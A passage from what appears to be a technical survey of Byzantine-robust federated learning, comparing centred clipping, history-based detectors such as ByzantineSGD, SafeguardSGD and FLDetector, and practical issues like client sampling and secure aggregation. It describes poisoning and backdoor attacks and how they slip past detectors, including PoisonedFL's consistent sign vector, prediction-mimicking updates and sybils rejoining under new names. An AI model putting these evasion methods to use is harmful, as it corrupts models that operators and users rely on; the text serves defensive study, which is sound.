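To remove the pull of distant updates, Wang and colleagues replace the Huber loss with the *truncated-quadratic* loss. It is the same up to $\tau$ but stays constant at $\tau^2/2$ beyond it. An update beyond the radius then has no effect on where the minimum lies, and a pass becomes

$$v'=v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\lVert x_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

In the example where the server starts at the honest average, the new rule ignores the distant vectors and the error is zero. The rule has the same worst-case guarantee as centred clipping, with the same $\kappa$ and radius, so the improvement comes when the attackers are easy to spot.

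The truncated-quadratic rule is harsher on honest outliers than centred clipping is. If one client holds all the images of the digit 9, its updates may lie far from the rest in every round. Centred clipping shortens these updates, so the model still learns something about 9s, while the truncated-quadratic rule discards them.

The radius limits how many honest clients this can affect. The squared radius $\tau^2$ is $(1-\delta)/\delta$ times the average squared distance of honest updates from the reference point. At most a share $\delta/(1-\delta)$ of the honest clients can be that far away, since otherwise the average would be higher. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, the server could therefore drop at most 5 of the 20 honest ones in a pass. But Wang and colleagues suggest that a server that does not know the number of malicious clients should assume the maximum, which is 12 out of 25. The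 radius then barely exceeds the typical honest distance, and the server could drop up to 12 in every 13 honest clients.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rules, using a Huber estimator with ten passes per round to represent centred clipping. The MNIST runs had 6 malicious clients out of 20 and half the data sorted by label, while the CIFAR-10 runs had 4 out of 25 and 40% of the data sorted. In both sets of runs, clients sent momentum.

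| Attack | MNIST, clipping | MNIST, truncated | CIFAR-10, clipping | CIFAR-10, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 96.6% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| "A little is enough" | 95.1% | 93.4% | 70.7% | 69.1% |
| Mimic | 96.3% | 95.0% | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| Label flipping | 96.5% | 96.6% | 67.1% | 71.5% |
| Sign flipping | 9.8% | 95.4% | 59.8% | 68.4% |
| Enlarged reversed average | 80.2% | 96.4% | 42.2% | 68.2% |

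Centred clipping reaches only 9.8% accuracy under sign flipping on MNIST, which is no better than guessing. It also does badly when attackers send the reversed average, enlarged 7 times on MNIST and about 16 times on CIFAR-10. It works well against random vectors, probably because they point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. That would also explain why it withstood random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$ in the 2021 experiments but fails here against much shorter vectors that all point the same way.

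The bias formula does not fully explain these results. It predicts a larger error with more malicious clients, but under the enlarged reversed average attack on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of centred clipping rose from 11.3% with two malicious clients to 35.8% with three and 42.2% with four.

The truncated-quadratic rule does slightly worse under "a little is enough" and the mimic attack. In both attacks no update is far away, and dropping updates can only remove useful ones. On MNIST with six malicious clients, the rule trailed by 1.3 points under the mimic attack when 50% of the data was sorted, 2.1 points at 60% and 3.0 points at 70%. This would be expected if the rule dropped more honest clients as their data diverged.

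*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison with 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. On MNIST, centred clipping got markedly worse as the malicious share rose, and it diverged under a combination of two attacks, with and without bucketing. On CIFAR-10, it diverged when 40% of the clients sent reversed gradients and 90% of each class's images went to one group of clients, while the best existing rule reached 56.2%. When 40% of clients flipped labels and the data was split less unevenly, centred clipping did no better than Bulyan, the best existing rule, which reached 62.2%.

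Both papers propose an alternative to centred clipping, and may have tuned centred clipping less carefully than their own methods. Neither tests the relocated attack. That attack would probably also work against the truncated-quadratic rule, because that rule also counts an update inside the radius in full, and the error is again $k\tau/(n-k)$.

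## Scoring and removing clients by their record

Unlike centred clipping, a detector uses clients' records to decide which are malicious, and the server then removes them or reduces their weight. Some detectors look for clients whose updates drift steadily away from everyone else's, while others look for clients whose updates are hard to predict from their earlier ones. Either test can miss an attack that the other catches.

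### Comparing sums with a median client

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed a detector for convex losses called ByzantineSGD. Each client sends one gradient per round, and the server keeps two running totals for each client $i$:

$$B_i=\sum_t g_{i,t},\qquad A_i=\sum_t g_{i,t}\cdot(w_t-w_1).$$

$B_i$ is a vector with one entry per model parameter. $A_i$ is a single number that measures how much the client's gradients line up with the model's movement since the start of training.

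The test on $B_i$ works because an honest client's gradient error has mean zero in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The expected squared length of the summed errors is therefore the sum of their expected squared lengths. If no single error is longer than $V$, this is at most $V^2T$ after $T$ rounds, so the sum is typically no longer than $V\sqrt T$. A malicious client that adds the same vector of length $a$ in every round shifts its sum by $aT$.

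The server doesn't know the true sum, so it compares each client with a *median client*, which is any client whose sum lies within a set distance of more than half of the clients' sums. Every honest client qualifies. Because honest clients are the majority, a malicious client can qualify only if its sum is within that distance of at least one honest client's sum.

Let $p$ be the failure probability that the operator accepts, and let $C=\ln(16nT/p)$ for $n$ clients. A client has to pass three tests in every round to stay in training.

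- Its sum $B_i$ lies within $4V\sqrt{TC}$ of the median client's sum.
- Its total $A_i$ lies within $4DV\sqrt{TC}$ of the median total, where $D$ is the furthest the model may move from its starting point.
- Its current gradient lies within $4V$ of a median gradient, which the server picks in the same way.

The server removes a client that fails any test and never readmits it. Training continues from the current model, because the tests also limit the damage a client can do before it fails one.

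The second test catches clients whose errors cancel in $B_i$ but still do harm. Suppose a model with one parameter starts at 0 and then alternates between 1 and $-1$. A malicious client adds $-0.3$ to its gradient when the parameter is 1 and $+0.3$ when it is $-1$, so it always pushes the parameter away from 0. These errors sum to zero, but each adds $-0.3$ to $A_i$, so $A_i$ drifts steadily.

A malicious client that passes all the tests can introduce a total error of at most $10V\sqrt{TC}$ over $T$ rounds. Its average error per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$, so the server doesn't have to catch every malicious client.

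However, the thresholds are wide. With 25 clients and a 1% chance of failure, a client that shifts each gradient by $0.3V$ reaches the limit on $B_i$ only if training lasts more than about 3,300 rounds. In a run of 1,000 rounds, its sum is off by $300V$, below the limit of about $530V$.

### What bounded noise is for

ByzantineSGD needs a fixed limit $V$ on the noise because it removes clients permanently. Its proof has to show that no honest client crosses a threshold in any round, and the inequality it uses applies only to noise of limited length. For 25 clients and 1,000 rounds, the inequality implies that every honest client's sum stays within about $8.4V\sqrt T$ of the true sum throughout training, except with a small probability.

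If only the variance $\sigma^2$ is bounded, an honest client can occasionally send a very long gradient, and a single one could push its sum over the threshold. Chebyshev's inequality, the standard bound for this case, guarantees only that a sum is off by more than $k\sigma\sqrt T$ with probability at most $1/k^2$. To ensure with 99% probability that none of 25 honest clients is removed in the last round alone, the server would need $k=50$, which lets attackers deviate much further without being removed.

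The assumption also improves the convergence rate. For non-convex losses, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to reach a small gradient grows with $1/n+\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine fraction. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for worker momentum assumes only bounded variance, and the corresponding factor is $1/n+\delta$. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the factors are 0.02 and 0.11, ignoring constants and logarithms.

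Both proofs for sums of gradients also assume that every honest client's gradient equals the shared gradient on average, which holds only for IID data. With non-IID data, the server would eventually remove honest clients with unusual data along with attackers.

### Windows and resets

Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that ByzantineSGD failed in training a ResNet, since a simple attack either made it reject most honest clients or ruined training. Their later method, SafeguardSGD, replaces the total $A_i$ with two sums of each client's gradients, one over a short window and one over a longer one, and resets both to zero at fixed intervals. The server removes a client if either sum is too far from the median client's. The proof uses the short window to show that the loss falls while the gradient is large, and the long window to show that the model escapes from saddle points.

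The experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. The windows were one and six epochs (passes through the training data) long. Without malicious clients, accuracy was 91.7%. The last column gives the best result among the median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which judges updates using a few samples. Krum also ran with only three attackers, because four exceed its limit.

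| Attack | Malicious clients caught | SafeguardSGD | Best memoryless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A little is enough", $z=0.3$ | all | 91.8% | 33.4% |
| Sign flipping | all | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Label flipping | none | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | none | 91.4% | 79.3% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.6 | none | 89.3% | 74.5% |
| Reversed gradient, scaled by 0.7 | 0 to 4 | 92.1% | 33.4% |

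When SafeguardSGD catches nobody, the server takes a plain average of all ten clients, so the history contributed nothing to three of the six results. The comparison leaves out a plain average, which would have done about as well in those three. The history did help in the first two rows. A malicious client's distance from the median client grew linearly once it began the "a little is enough" attack, while an honest client's grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

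Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the scaled reversals to stay near the thresholds. On CIFAR-100, the reversal scaled by 0.6 cut accuracy to 60%, compared with about 68% under the attacks that SafeguardSGD caught.

Their thresholds came from an automated procedure that first runs the task on a client known to be honest. A server in federated learning usually has no such client.

SafeguardSGD can also readmit every client whenever the longer window restarts. The proof still holds because it requires the set of malicious clients to stay fixed only within each window. A client that malfunctioned temporarily can then rejoin and contribute its data, and the defence still works if clients switch between honest and malicious from one window to the next. In a test with resets every six epochs, accuracy stayed high under the "a little is enough" attack.

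### Predicting each client's next update

FLDetector compares each client with its own past instead of with the other clients. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, start from an exact relation between an honest client's successive gradients. If the client uses all its data each time,

$$g_{i,t}=g_{i,t-1}+H_{i,t}\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

$H_{i,t}$ is the *Hessian* (the matrix of second derivatives) of the client's loss, averaged along the straight line between the two models. It describes how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change.

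An honest client with unusual data can satisfy this relation as well as any other. Suppose three clients have the one-parameter losses $(x-c)^2/2$ with $c=0$, 1 and 10. Their gradients at $x=5$ are 5, 4 and $-5$, so the third looks suspicious beside the others. When the model moves to 4.8, the gradients become 4.8, 3.8 and $-5.2$. All three have changed by $-0.2$, so the third client is as predictable as the others. A client that sends 3 in the first round and $-2$ in the next misses its predicted value of 2.8 by 4.8.

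The full Hessian would have trillions of entries for a model with 1.7 million parameters, so FLDetector uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to estimate only its product with the model's latest change. It makes one estimate for all clients, from the last $N$ changes in the shared model and in the aggregated update ($N=10$ by default). A round of detection then works as follows.

1. The server predicts each client's update as $\hat g_{i,t}=g_{i,t-1}+\hat H_t(w_t-w_{t-1})$.
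2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update that the client sent, and divides it by the sum of all clients' distances in that round.
3. It averages each client's results over the last $N$ rounds to get a *suspicious score*.
4. It applies the *Gap statistic*, which checks whether the scores fall into separate groups more clearly than random scores would. If they form one group, training continues.
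5. Otherwise it splits the clients into two groups by score, removes the whole group with the higher average, and restarts training from the beginning with the remaining clients.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues state that the required storage is proportional to $N$ times the size of the model. For the image classifier with 1,663,370 parameters, this storage is about 133 megabytes. The prediction also needs each client's last update, which adds about 665 megabytes for 100 clients.

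The operator sets no threshold, but the method has other weak points. Step 5 always removes the clients with the higher scores, even if the attackers are more predictable than the honest clients. With random batches, an honest client's previous and new updates contain independent noise, so its prediction error is about 1.4 times the noise in one gradient, however good the Hessian estimate is. Averaging distances over ten rounds makes the score steadier but not lower.

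The published algorithm also stops detection after the first removal. An attacker could let the server remove a few easily detected clients and then begin the real attack, unless the server runs the detector again.

The accompanying theorem assumes IID data and concludes that malicious clients that send their reversed gradient in every round have a higher expected score than honest clients. But the proof treats such a client's previous update as an honest gradient, although the client reversed that one too. The prediction error is therefore only about twice the change in the gradient between rounds, not twice the gradient itself. This is still larger than an honest client's error if there is no batch noise and the Hessian estimate is good, but the margin is much smaller than the proof implies.

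### How well prediction works

Zhang, Cao and colleagues tested FLDetector with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 on FEMNIST. In each case 28% of the clients were malicious, every client took part in every round, and detection began in round 50. On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every malicious client under all four attacks and all four aggregation rules, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 20% of honest clients. The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with either a plain average or the median as the aggregation rule.

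| Attack | Honest flagged, average | Malicious missed, average | Honest flagged, median | Malicious missed, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Enlarged backdoor | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoor split among attackers | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| "A little is enough" backdoor | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Detection works better with the median, probably because a less distorted aggregate gives a better Hessian estimate. On CIFAR-10 with the median, the untargeted attack cut accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and removing the flagged clients restored it to 65.9%. The plain average is still unsafe after removal, because one missed client can control it. On MNIST, FLDetector missed 11% of the clients running the enlarged backdoor, and the backdoor still worked on 99.6% of marked images.

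They also let attackers reduce their prediction errors by doing less damage. Detection became less accurate on CIFAR-10, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low because the attack was weaker.

Other researchers got much worse results. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran FLDetector on FEMNIST with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious, and it missed all 60. Their set-up differed from the original because they had added slight noise to the images or labels to make the task harder. They attribute the failure to honest FEMNIST updates lying far apart, which lets malicious ones blend in. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector was inaccurate in many cases with non-IID data. It proposes tracing malicious clients after an attack instead, and reports nearly perfect accuracy for this method.

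Khan and colleagues then built an attack against the server's prediction. Each malicious client computes the update the server will expect and adds a harmful vector about as long as a typical prediction error. The attackers know all the honest updates. The table gives results with 20% of the clients malicious.

| Dataset | Honest flagged, FedSGD | Malicious missed, FedSGD | Honest flagged, FedAvg | Malicious missed, FedAvg |
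|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The method failed badly on MNIST with FedSGD, where the server removed nearly half of the honest clients and kept all the attackers. The malicious clients' updates were close enough to the predicted updates that the honest clients looked like the unpredictable group.

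Another way to predict is to treat the clients' models as a time series. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes FLANDERS, which fits a forecasting model to the clients' models from recent rounds and scores each client by how far it departs from the forecast. *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, a later version of the work by Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, targets cases in which malicious clients far outnumber honest ones. However, the forecast needs clean models from the start, because if a client sends poisoned models from the first round, when the server has no history, its later poisoned models match its record and it may get a low score.

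*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) uses a simplified detector of this type as a baseline. The server keeps a buffer of recent updates and raises an alarm when one lies unusually far from their centre. The paper's own method trains several copies of the model and looks for abnormal differences between them instead of scoring updates.

### Reputation and long and short histories

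Several defences test each client's update every round and also keep a record across rounds. *CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) uses cosine similarity to judge how credible each client's update is in the current round, then raises or lowers the client's *reputation*, which reflects its past contributions as well as the current one. As in FoolsGold, very similar updates count against a client, but its reputation can recover.

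Awan and colleagues motivated CONTRA by comparing earlier defences on MNIST with 100 clients, of which 5%, 10%, 33% or 50% flipped labels. Under a plain average, the attack cut accuracy from 90% to 76.8%. Krum failed to stop 70% to 90% of the attacks on non-IID data, and FoolsGold penalised honest clients on IID data. They report that CONTRA cut the attack success rate by 70% and the loss of accuracy by 50% compared with a leading defence. Their threat model assumes that honest clients' data cover every class, which makes the non-IID case easier than if a single client held all the examples of a class.

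*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces MUD-HoG, which separates malicious clients from merely unreliable ones, such as a camera that takes blurred pictures. The server keeps two records for each client. The *short history* is the average of the client's last $l$ updates, and the *long history* is the sum of all its updates, as in FoolsGold. This means storing $l+1$ vectors per client, however long training lasts. The server then checks for each type of client in a fixed order.

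1. It flags clients whose short history points away from the median client's, which is a sign of sign flipping.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories. Clients that add noise and clients with poor data both end up apart from the rest, and the server separates them at the largest gap in distance, on the assumption that deliberate noise puts a client further away.
3. It looks for targeted attackers, whose accumulated updates resemble each other because they share a goal.
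4. It gives unreliable clients a reduced weight, excludes malicious ones, and counts everyone else in full.

Gupta and colleagues compared MUD-HoG with six other methods on two datasets, using non-IID data and four types of attack at once. They report that it tolerated up to 47.5% malicious clients, losing about one point of accuracy, and up to 10% unreliable ones. They assume that malicious clients attack in every round, and they don't test backdoors. An attacker that pauses for $l$ rounds could clear its short history. The gap in step 2 also depends on how much noise an attacker adds, so a careful attacker could pass as a client with a bad camera and keep a reduced weight.

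### Attackers that stay consistent

FLDetector assumes that malicious updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) designed an attack called PoisonedFL that violates this assumption. They first found that under one earlier attack, more than 40% of the parameters in a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next during most of training, so later rounds partly undid the damage of earlier ones.

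PoisonedFL picks a random direction once and keeps it. The attacker draws a vector $s$ of plus and minus ones, one for each parameter, and in round $t$ every fake client sends

$$k_t\odot s,$$

where $k_t$ is a vector of positive sizes and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Pushing a model far enough in almost any random direction ruins it, so the attacker needs no information about honest clients. To choose $k_t$, the attacker subtracts its own contribution from the last change in the shared model and copies the relative sizes of what remains, which makes the update look more like an honest one.

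The attacker also checks whether the attack is working by counting how many parameters moved in the direction of $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, about half the parameters would match by chance. If the count isn't significantly above half, the attacker makes its updates smaller. With 1,663,370 parameters, 50.1% matching is already significant at the 1% level the attacker uses, so it can detect a very faint effect on the model.

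These malicious updates always point in the same direction and vary only in size, so they change little between rounds and pass FLDetector. An honest client that trains on random batches has fresh noise in every update and can therefore have a higher suspicious score than a malicious one.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL on five datasets with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, using a plain average and eight defences, including FLDetector. The attack raised the error rate by at least 15.8 percentage points in all 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, and in 29 of them the model did no better than random guessing. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of consistency on FLDetector, because the server drew only 10% of the clients each round, whereas Zhang, Cao and colleagues had every client take part in every round.

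Xie, Fang and Gong then tried to defend against their own attack by looking for clients whose updates keep the same signs across many rounds, since honest updates usually don't. The attacker got around this by flipping a small, random part of $s$ in each round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

The flips would not hide the attack from a sum of gradients. If the attacker flips a random 10% of the signs each round, the average push in each parameter is still 80% of its original size, and the sum still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. None of the eight defences keeps such a sum for each client, so the results don't show how ByzantineSGD or SafeguardSGD, which do, would perform. With IID data, these two defences would in principle catch PoisonedFL if training lasted long enough. With non-IID data, honest clients can also drift steadily, so the server would have to tolerate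 some drift, and an attacker could avoid detection by staying within that limit.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. In its method, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset during training and uses it to identify malicious clients. This check doesn't depend on whether a client's updates are consistent over time, so it avoids the assumption that PoisonedFL exploits. But its accuracy is limited by the quality of the generated data, and an honest client with examples that the dataset doesn't represent could still look malicious.

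### What a wrong removal costs

A detector that checks every client in every round has many chances to make a mistake. If each check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly removing an honest client, and the checks were independent, the client would have a 63% chance of removal within 1,000 rounds. This is why the thresholds in ByzantineSGD depend on the number of rounds and are so wide.

Wrongly removing an honest client loses its data, which matters most when no other client has similar data, and increases the attackers' share of the remaining clients. The next table applies two published results for FLDetector to 100 clients and compares removing the flagged clients with halving their weight. The first result is for the "a little is enough" backdoor on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation, and the second is for Khan and colleagues' attack on MNIST with FedSGD.

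| Clients flagged | Malicious share before | After removal | After halving the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 72 honest, 26 of 28 malicious | 28% | 3% | 18% |
| 36 of 80 honest, 0 of 20 malicious | 20% | 31% | 24% |

Removal is much better when the detector is mostly right, even though it also excludes 11 honest clients. When the detector is wrong, removal does more harm than halving the weight, and it leaves in attackers that the server no longer flags. With reduced weights, the server also keeps receiving the client's updates and can correct its mistake.

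Detection mistakes also make any later repair less effective. *FedRecover* (2022) rebuilds a poisoned model from stored updates once a detector has identified the malicious clients. Khan and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, where an attack had cut accuracy from 82% to 66%. With 30% of malicious clients missed and 30% of honest ones wrongly removed, the rebuilt model reached only 67%. When both rates were 50%, every client's own accuracy was below the poisoned model's overall 66%.

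Temporary removal, as in SafeguardSGD with resets, limits the effect of wrongly removing a client to one window, but it also lets attackers return at every reset. With resets every six epochs over 140 epochs, they return 23 times, and if the server needs one epoch to catch them each time, they take part in about a sixth of the training. Temporary removal works well against small, steady shifts, which need time to do damage. It is dangerous against a single enormous update, the attack that defeated SafeguardSGD in Karimireddy and colleagues' test, so a server that readmits clients also needs to limit the length of each update.

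*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) uses the history only to decide whether to run a second, stricter test. The server first compares each client's model with that client's earlier model and with the last shared model. If the similarity is low, the server runs the second test, which compares the clients with each other. An honest client whose data have changed would have to fail both tests to be removed, so the first test can be sensitive. However, a consistent attack such as PoisonedFL may never trigger the second test.

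## Fitting a defence to a real deployment and testing it

An operator who wants to use past updates must check whether the server can recognise a returning client, how often clients return, whether the server is allowed to access individual updates and how much it can store. A defence that does well in experiments can be useless in a system that doesn't meet one of its requirements on these points.

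### Sybils that rejoin under new names

Fung and colleagues use the name *churners* for sybils that leave and rejoin so that the server cannot link their activity. FoolsGold does not cover them, because each new name starts with an empty history. In the earlier example, two sybils whose noise was three times as long as their poisoning vector kept full weight for five rounds. If they rejoined under new names every five rounds, they would never lose any weight, and they would need 400 identities for a run of 1,000 rounds. Rejoining works only if the sybils' updates look different from each other in a single round. If the noise is half as long as the poisoning vector, the sybils have a similarity of 0.8 in their first round, and FoolsGold can remove them at once.

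When a detector bans a client, the ban applies only to the name that client used, so an attacker can rejoin under a new one. Centred clipping keeps no record of individual clients, so changing names doesn't help an attacker, but using several names in the same round still increases the attacker's influence.

Registering all participants in advance, as Karimireddy and colleagues suggest, is easy among ten hospitals. Registration makes new identities hard to obtain, so a banned client stays banned and an attacker can't easily create hundreds of clients. But registered clients can still be malicious. An attacker who owns 50 phones can register all 50, and one who takes over an honest client's device inherits its history of honest updates, which malicious updates would take many rounds to outweigh in FoolsGold.

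Registration also deters honest users. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that admission systems often require effort from users or an invitation, which slows adoption. That matters most when training is meant to run unnoticed in the background. The server could instead admit anyone and give newcomers a low weight at first, but in a large population of phones nearly every client is a newcomer.

The Systopia lab, which developed FoolsGold, is studying how clients that repeatedly connect and disconnect (churn) could harm a model and weaken existing defences (Systopia lab, *ML Security*).

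### Clients that rarely take part

If the server draws 10 of 1,000 clients in each round, each client takes part about once in 100 rounds, or ten times in a run of 1,000 rounds. A malicious client that adds $0.3\sigma$ to each report stands out by three standard errors after 100 reports, which takes about 10,000 rounds at this rate.

Worker momentum also works less well when clients participate this rarely. At $\beta=0.9$, the gradients in a client's momentum are on average nine participations old, which is 900 rounds here, and the model has changed a great deal in that time. After ten participations, the weights in the average sum to only 0.65. A lower $\beta$ gives a shorter memory but removes less noise. Centred clipping still has a recent reference point because the last aggregate is always one round old, but that aggregate comes from ten other clients and their data.

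Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, conclude that relying on earlier gradients is impractical when the server draws few clients from a large population. They analyse FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule and no history. Each client takes $K$ local steps on fresh batches, so its update is roughly an average of $K$ gradients. With a good rule, the error that malicious clients can cause, and that more rounds do not remove, is of the order of

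$$\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right),$$

where the server draws $\hat n$ clients, its rule tolerates $\hat b$ malicious ones, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because of their data.

Local steps reduce noise variance within a round, much as momentum does across rounds. Taking $K=35$ local steps cuts the variance 35-fold, compared with 19-fold for momentum at $\beta=0.9$. The client's learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/K$, or the clients' models drift apart. When Allouah and colleagues raised $K$ from 5 to 35 on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy under the stronger attacks improved. Neither local steps nor momentum reduces $\zeta^2$.

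### Rounds with a malicious majority

Sampling only a few clients per round also lets attackers outnumber honest clients by chance. If 20% of a large population is malicious, a sample of ten contains at least six malicious clients in about 0.6% of rounds. A run of 1,000 rounds would have about six such rounds on average and about a 0.2% chance of having none. At least half the sampled clients are malicious in 3.3% of rounds, and no robust rule's guarantee holds in those rounds.

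Allouah and colleagues calculate how large the draw must be. Let $q$ be the malicious share of all clients, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the required probability that no round has too many malicious clients. A sufficient number is

$$\hat n_{\text{th}}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{-\tfrac12\ln\big(4q(1-q)\big)}\right\rceil+2 .$$

They also give a second, larger number of clients, beyond which drawing more no longer improves the order of the error that attackers cause. The table gives both numbers for 500 rounds and $p=0.99$.

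| Malicious share of all clients | Draw sufficient for convergence | Draw beyond which the error hardly improves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

If a number exceeds the population, the server has to use every client. The second number is higher at 10% than at 20% because the achievable error is lower at 10%, and reaching it takes a more exact sample. Longer training increases the numbers only slightly. At a 20% share, ten times as many rounds require about ten more clients per draw.

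The first number is conservative. In an experiment on FEMNIST with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round, about half the number the formula gives. Allouah and colleagues also prove that the formula overestimates the required number by at most a constant factor. Drawing far fewer clients than the formula gives will probably let the attackers control at least one round.

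### Limiting the damage of a bad round

A server that cannot sample enough clients can limit how much one bad round changes the model. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) does this by clipping changes in gradients.

1. The server keeps an estimate of the gradient and moves the model with it.
2. In most rounds, each drawn client computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, on the same batch, and sends the difference.
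3. The server clips each difference to a length proportional to the distance the model has just moved, $\lambda\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert$. If the loss is smooth, an honest difference is also at most proportional to that distance.
4. It combines the clipped differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.
5. Occasionally, with probability $p$, it draws a larger group instead. These clients compute gradients on all their data, and the server replaces its estimate with their robust aggregate.

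Clients don't need to store anything from earlier rounds. Even if every client in a small sample is malicious, the estimate moves by at most about the clipping length. The proof covers samples of a single client.

The larger group has to be big enough that malicious clients never exceed the share the rule tolerates. With 200 malicious clients among 1,000 and a rule that tolerates 40%, the group needs 500 clients at once, which may be hard to gather when the clients are phones. Allouah and colleagues also object that the error left by non-IID data grows in proportion to $1/p$. If the larger group takes part once in 100 rounds, the bound on that error is 100 times higher than if it took part in every round.

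Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method against an attack called *shift-back*. Malicious clients behave honestly until they form a majority in some round, then send the vector that would return the model to its starting point. The experiment trained a simple classifier with 15 honest and 5 malicious clients, sampling four clients per round. Malicious clients have a majority in about 3% of such samples, and without clipping that was enough to keep the model at its starting point. With clipping, the model converged to the exact solution. Each client's update history would help little against this attack, because malicious clients behave honestly until the round in which they attack.

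They also propose adding the same clipping to other methods, including worker momentum. The new aggregate is then

$$\hat m_t=\hat m_{t-1}+\text{Agg}\big(\text{clip}(m_{i,t}-\hat m_{t-1})\big),$$

where Agg is any robust rule and the clipping length is again $\lambda\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert$. With a plain average as Agg, this is centred clipping with a changing radius. The last step of the model was $\eta\lVert\hat m_{t-1}\rVert$ long, so the radius is $\lambda\eta$ times the length of the last aggregate. If $\lambda\eta=0.1$ and the rule's output is never longer than its longest input, a wholly malicious round changes the aggregate by at most 10% of its length. Honest clients face the same limit when they have to correct it.

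On non-IID MNIST data with 20 clients, 5 of them malicious, training with clipping did at least as well as training without it. Without clipping, neither of the two aggregation rules tested withstood the shift-back attack. The paper gives no proof for combining clipping with momentum.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* proposes that the server combine new momentum from the sampled clients with the last momentum it received from each absent client. The proportion of malicious clients in each aggregation then equals their proportion in the whole population. But if the server samples 10 of 1,000 clients each round, the other 990 vectors are about 100 rounds old on average, and the server has to store them all.

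### Secure aggregation

Individual updates can reveal a client's training data, so secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. The server then cannot use the median, Krum, FoolsGold or any detector that scores individual updates. FoolsGold also leaves the operator with a lasting record of each client. In the small MNIST classifier, for example, the history of a client that holds only 3s reveals that digit.

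Karimireddy and colleagues state that centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation because one pass is often enough. The arithmetic works for one pass, since the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. Clients can work out the reference point $v$ from successive models, so each could clip its own difference before the protocol hides it. A second pass would need another run of the protocol because it starts from a new reference point.

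However, the server can no longer check whether clients have clipped. In Karimireddy and colleagues' published algorithm, the aggregator clips every client's vector, so it has to see each one. If clients do the clipping, a malicious one can skip it. In the earlier five-client example, the aggregate would then be $(-1,0)$, as under a plain average, instead of $(0.8,0)$. Malinovsky and colleagues leave clipping to the server for this reason.

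The claim therefore holds only if clients can prove that their hidden vectors are no longer than $\tau$. Cryptographic proofs can do this, but they add computation and communication beyond what Karimireddy and colleagues describe for centred clipping. A compromise with less overhead is to run secure aggregation within small groups and let the server clip each group's average. This is bucketing with hidden members, so one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average, and the server learns somewhat more about each client than it would from a single sum. Clients compute momentum themselves, so it causes no difficulty.

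### Storage

A model with 25 million parameters takes 100 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so full histories for 1,000 clients take 100 gigabytes. SafeguardSGD keeps two sums per client, so it would need 200 gigabytes. The table compares smaller records for the same 1,000 clients, assuming an output layer of 20,000 weights.

| What the server keeps | Size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One full sum per client | 100 GB | The order of the updates |
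| Sum for the output layer only | 80 MB | Everything in earlier layers |
| 1,000 random combinations per client | 4 MB | The values of single parameters |
| One score per client | 4 KB | The direction of the updates |
| Last aggregate only | 100 MB | Which client sent what |

For deep networks, FoolsGold compares only the clients' updates to the output layer. An attacker who knows this could try to place a backdoor in the earlier layers while making the sybils' output-layer updates differ from one another.

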